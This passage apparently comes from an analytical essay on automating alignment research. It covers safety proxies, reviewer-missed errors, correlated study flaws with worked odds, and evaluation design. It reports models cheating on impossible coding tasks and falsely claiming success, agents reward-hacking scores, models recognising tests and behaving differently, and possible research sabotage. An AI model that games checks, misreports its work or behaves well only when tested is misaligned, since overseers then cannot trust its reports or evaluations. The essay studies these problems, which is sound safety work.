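| Little explored | Partly; each failure has a literature | Yes | Yes |
| Open to experiment | Yes | Yes | Only through substitutes for real use |
| Too large for manual search | Yes | Yes | Yes, and perhaps too large for heuristics |
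| Rich in heuristics | Yes | Some | Few that anyone could test on such a model |
| Able to generate, prune and evaluate | Yes, using benchmarks | Evaluation is partial | Evaluation is the unsolved part |
| Naturally represented | Yes, as code and training data | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Reducing a measured failure, such as sycophancy, meets nearly all the conditions, but people have already explored the problem. Almost all the methods Anthropic's agents used against sycophancy built on one well-known approach, as Lenat might have predicted. The lack of novelty matters more to someone studying discovery than to a developer, who can use an old method if it works.

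A circuit is better suited to experiments than most of Lenat's subjects, because an agent can alter any part of the network and run it again. Evaluation is harder because researchers have few explanations they know to be right, and an agent has to describe the network using words and components that people chose.

Judging the safety of a more capable model resembles exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, which Lenat considered poorly suited to automated discovery because it is almost completely unexplored but offers no way to experiment. AI researchers can experiment on the new model, but they want to know how it will behave in real use, where it will have more power and more chances to do harm. Dangerous situations may also be rare. If a model would do something disastrous in one conversation in a million, a million randomly chosen test conversations would have a 37% chance of missing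 it. Heuristics can help testers choose conversations more likely to reveal the behavior, but nobody can be sure that heuristics developed on weaker models will still work.

Lenat accepted that a human expert at a terminal could sometimes replace experiments, but thought this was never quite as good. Safety assessments rely on human judgement in much the same way.

His list also omits a separate check after the search, since by evaluation he meant scoring candidates during it. He hardly needed a separate check for the wargame, because the tournament itself was one. For safety research, such a check may matter more than anything on the list.

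### Safety measured by proxies

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the checks available for safety research are not good enough. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can state the exact criteria. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because they think assessing a new model depends on many of these.

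Their first premise is that developers can't measure the safety of an advanced model directly, because that would mean putting it in a position to cause serious harm and seeing whether it did. Developers use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, probes, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Suppose an agent reports that a probe catches 95% of the lies told by a model trained to lie. Even if the figure is correct, someone still has to judge how well the probe would work on a more capable model that had learned to lie by itself.

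Alignment work that looks well defined also requires judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Each decision is small, but together they affect how informative the result is. Researchers trying to make models more capable have less of this problem, since they can usually measure the ability they want.

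Ordinary science often uses proxies too. Adam's growth curves were proxies, but its builders could back some of them up by testing purified proteins. The premise is convincing because safety assessors have no equivalent test, at least before the model is in use.

### Errors that reviewers miss

The second premise is that the errors left in AI research will be the ones people are worst at noticing, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and has little effect on the rest.

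Suppose a set of AI-written reports contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 82 errors and miss 18. Training then removes 80 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers of the new reports catch 10 errors and miss 10. The work has improved, but less than it appears, because the number of errors reviewers find has fallen by 88% while the number they miss has fallen by only 44%.

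The premise therefore doesn't establish that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect more hidden errors. Agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because people wouldn't make them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and arguments about very capable systems may use concepts that no human reviewer understands.

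Current models do misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But these are cases the testers caught, so they are weak evidence about errors that nobody catches. One experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose would give better evidence. Researchers would plant known errors in a collection of research papers and count how many get past reviewers.

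### Ten favourable studies

The third premise is about combining studies. Suppose researchers run ten studies of a new model. Each comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it isn't, so one favourable result multiplies the odds of safety by 3. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes all ten favourable regardless. They might all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, an example that Bowkis and colleagues use. The probabilities of ten favourable results become:

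if the model is safe: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.414

if it is unsafe: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

The ratio is now only about 4 to 1, so a person who began with even odds should be about 80% confident that the model is safe, instead of 99.998%.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Odds from four favourable studies | Odds from ten favourable studies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 72 to 1 | 347 to 1 |
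| 1% | 37 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 10% | 6.4 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |

If the chance of a shared flaw is 1%, the last six of the ten studies add nothing to the case for safety, and if it is 10%, they weaken it. Even a safe model should fail about one study in ten, so a long run of favourable results begins to suggest a flaw. Starting from a 10% chance, ten favourable results raise the probability of a flaw to 39%. Nine favourable results and one unfavourable one would be far better evidence of safety, at about 2,800 to 1, because this particular flaw can't produce an unfavourable result.

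Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They used error rates from experiments with witnesses and assumed a 1% chance that the line-up was biased against the suspect. Under these assumptions, a court that started at even odds could not become 95% sure of guilt, however many witnesses unanimously identified the suspect.

Real flaws are more complicated than this. One might affect six studies out of ten, or make a safe model look dangerous. But once there are a few good studies, checking whether they share a flaw is likely to be more useful than running another of the same kind.

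No one has measured how often alignment studies share flaws. Some evidence suggests that AI models share errors, which would matter if several models did or reviewed the research. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers probably seem more plausible than others to anyone, so shared training need not explain all of the agreement.

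*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These figures make the models look less independent than they are, because the study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction even if they work independently. The multiple-choice evidence is better, and it suggests that a model from a different company is a less independent reviewer than one might hope.

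Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also share assumptions and blind spots, but they think the problem will be worse among agents with the same weights and training. This is plausible, but nobody has compared human researchers with such agents on alignment research.

### Deployment before correction

Scientists have often recovered from bad judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to give up the idea. A-Lab's mistaken claims of novelty stood for more than two years and did little harm. The fourth premise of Bowkis and colleagues is that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the error. Carlsmith draws a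 similar contrast with capabilities research, where a failed training run wastes time and money but researchers can try again.

This premise is the hardest to assess. A company can release a model gradually, monitor it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because models often write out their plans. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, early failures may be small enough to learn from. Gradual release doesn't protect against a first serious failure that people can't reverse, and there is no agreement about how capable a model would have to be to cause one.

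All four premises are at least plausible, but the argument shows only that an assessment could be badly wrong, and how, without showing how likely that is. The argument also depends on how much of the assessment rests on judgement. If one experiment could settle whether a model was scheming, correlated evidence would hardly matter.

### Automating the checkable work first

Carlsmith had proposed an answer to much of this a year earlier. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score has improved. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments, predictions and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue about an idea, and disagreements last much longer. These categories don't depend on how original the work is. Carlsmith counts Einstein's relativity, a great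 conceptual advance, as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

He expects most empirical alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, so agents could take it over fairly early. The agents could then run a great many experiments on how to check conceptual alignment research.

One of his suggestions is to keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then use the AI to try to reach the same results, perhaps by having two copies argue opposite sides. String theorists already know the answers, so the experiment would show which methods help people judge work beyond their own expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them.

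Carlsmith also wants to learn about the system that produces the research, because the same output can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on what produced it. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent one that good, and would find the same alibi less convincing from a cleverer suspect. Researchers could train an AI model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems of difficulty 3, which they can't check.

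This is a good answer to the worry about unnoticed errors, since planting mistakes gives a direct estimate of how many mistakes reviewers miss. It can also reduce the chance of a shared flaw. In the ten-study example, reducing that chance from 10% to 1% raises the odds from 4:1 to 35:1, which is higher than any number of extra favourable studies could raise them.

However, the reduction would be hard to justify by testing alone. Researchers could run all ten studies on models they knew to be unsafe and count how many passed all ten. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such models would pass, they would need to test about 300 and find that none did. *AuditBench* has 56 models, built from only 14 behaviours. The 300 would also have to resemble the new model in the ways that matter, and researchers would have to judge which ways those are.

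The step from difficulty 2 to difficulty 3 has a similar weakness, because something other than difficulty may also change. Anthropic's agents found a method that worked well on mathematics problems but worsened results on code. Anthropic could see this because it had correct answers for both. Nobody would have correct answers for the harder problems Carlsmith has in mind.

Formal proofs help less than their reliability suggests. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but researchers don't yet have a definition of "safe" that covers everything they care about.

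Carlsmith concedes that making the case for a model's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into an estimate of risk. But he is cautiously optimistic that people could do enough of this conceptual work themselves for a system about as good at alignment research as the best human experts. The limit to systems at roughly that level is important because tests of existing models bear more directly on them than on a superintelligence.

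Bowkis and colleagues disagree only in part. They recommend several of the same experiments but put more weight on a technical obstacle. A debate between AIs breaks a claim into steps that people can judge separately, which works if the claim follows logically from the steps. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the ten-study example, people could judge every study correctly and still get the odds wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. Existing methods don't solve this problem, and automating more experiments won't either unless some of them are about how to combine evidence.

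### What designing evaluations involves

Anthropic's view that the bottleneck is moving to evaluation design fits the problems it has studied so far. Wen and colleagues also hope to extend automation to tasks without automatic scores, and argue that a general solution to the weak-to-strong problem would help.

Some alignment failures are hard to score. Chen and colleagues point out that some will be new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimise. Others may appear only when a model works on something for days. If one trial takes two days instead of half an hour, an agent can make only about a hundredth as many attempts in the same time. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on alignment could therefore fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model to forecast new failures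 from how earlier models were trained and what went wrong with them, and building tools that turn a few examples of a failure into a test.

Agents may eventually design evaluations as well. But when Li and colleagues had agents at Meta build benchmarks without human help, the benchmarks were poor. The researchers also report that agents are not yet good enough at finding reward hacks. An agent that misses a loophole in another agent's work may well leave loopholes in its own benchmarks.

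*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) lists three ways an evaluation can go wrong. It may measure the wrong property, its setting may differ too much from real use, or people may draw conclusions that the results don't support. An automatic score can't rule out any of these. Designing a good evaluation therefore requires much of the judgement that Bowkis and colleagues consider unreliable.

Anthropic's view is probably right about where people's time will go, but calling the problem a bottleneck implies that more effort would solve it. More effort might be enough for sycophancy, because researchers can compare a new benchmark with how models treat real users. But if the first evaluations of a more capable model's safety share a fault, any number of new ones could have it too.

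### Models that can recognise a test

King points out that nature does not try to deceive an experimenter. The yeast in Adam's experiments did not grow differently because someone was measuring it, but a language model may be able to tell that researchers are testing it and could behave differently as a result.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The newest models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so today's best models can probably do better. The study didn't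 measure whether models consider the question when no one asks them to.

It is less clear how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. The researchers observed more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being tested. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Both results could be right, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, and saying so may not affect what it does.

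A test can still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that some high-stakes tasks would make a model suspicious even in real use, so the test is still a reasonable guide to how it would behave there. The risk comes from clues that appear only in tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

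A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce the kind of shared flaw in the ten-study example. Studies with different authors, methods and questions could all have favourable results for this one reason. Research on the model's activations might help, since it doesn't rely only on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a study in which Hua and others trained a model to act differently in tests, so they already knew what difference to look for. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

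Deliberate sabotage by the agents doing the research would make their results harder still to trust.

### Which lessons from older programs still apply

Today's agents search differently from AM or EURISKO. Wen and colleagues compare their agents with evolutionary search, which alters ideas and keeps those that score well. If a training run fails because its numbers grow out of control, an evolutionary search gets only a bad score and may drop the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, find the cause, change a setting and try again. Wen and colleagues also found that their agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed series of steps, because they went straight to full experiments without running small tests first. Older programs mostly had to follow the procedures their builders wrote.

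AM's trouble with long definitions seems to have largely disappeared. In the weak-to-strong study, methods became more complicated at first, but scores kept rising after complexity levelled off. In the study of ten failures, methods became more complex throughout. Chen and colleagues found that the more complex methods also scored higher, but mainly because they came later in a run. Among methods from the same stage, the link was weaker or reversed. Extra complexity may not have helped much, but it didn't ruin the search the way it ruined AM's.

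Lenat's advice to split heuristics into small slots was therefore largely a remedy for programs that edited code without understanding it. Haase's finding that one rule could work only once may also reflect this limitation, since an agent can write itself a new procedure. But the general problem of representation remains. King considers it an open question how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts its designers didn't specify.

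Lessons about scoring have lasted better. With a much better generator, AM would waste less time on useless definitions, but EURISKO would find more ways to raise its ratings without discovering anything. Anthropic's agents, which are far more capable, did find ways to score well without solving the problem. No program, however capable, could learn from a Newtonian simulator that Newton was wrong. These problems come from the gap between a score and what people want to know, so better search can't remove them and may make them worse.

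Many of the lessons about evidence also hold for better programs. Even a much better program may rediscover a known result, so somebody still has to check whether the result is new. Better agents can help with the literature search, but they have usually also read more of the papers that could have given them the answer.

The earlier programs are a limited guide here. Few are well known, and people remember those partly because something interesting happened to them. Lenat wrote that only further research with EURISKO, in new subjects and the ones it had already tried, could test his conditions. None of the older programs studied something that could tell it was being experimented on, so their record contains no example of how to deal with that.

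The comparison can also make alignment look harder than it is. Researchers can alter a neural network far more freely and quickly than a yeast cell, and Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capabilities research. On questions that such experiments can settle, agents may make progress much faster than the history of laboratory automation suggests.
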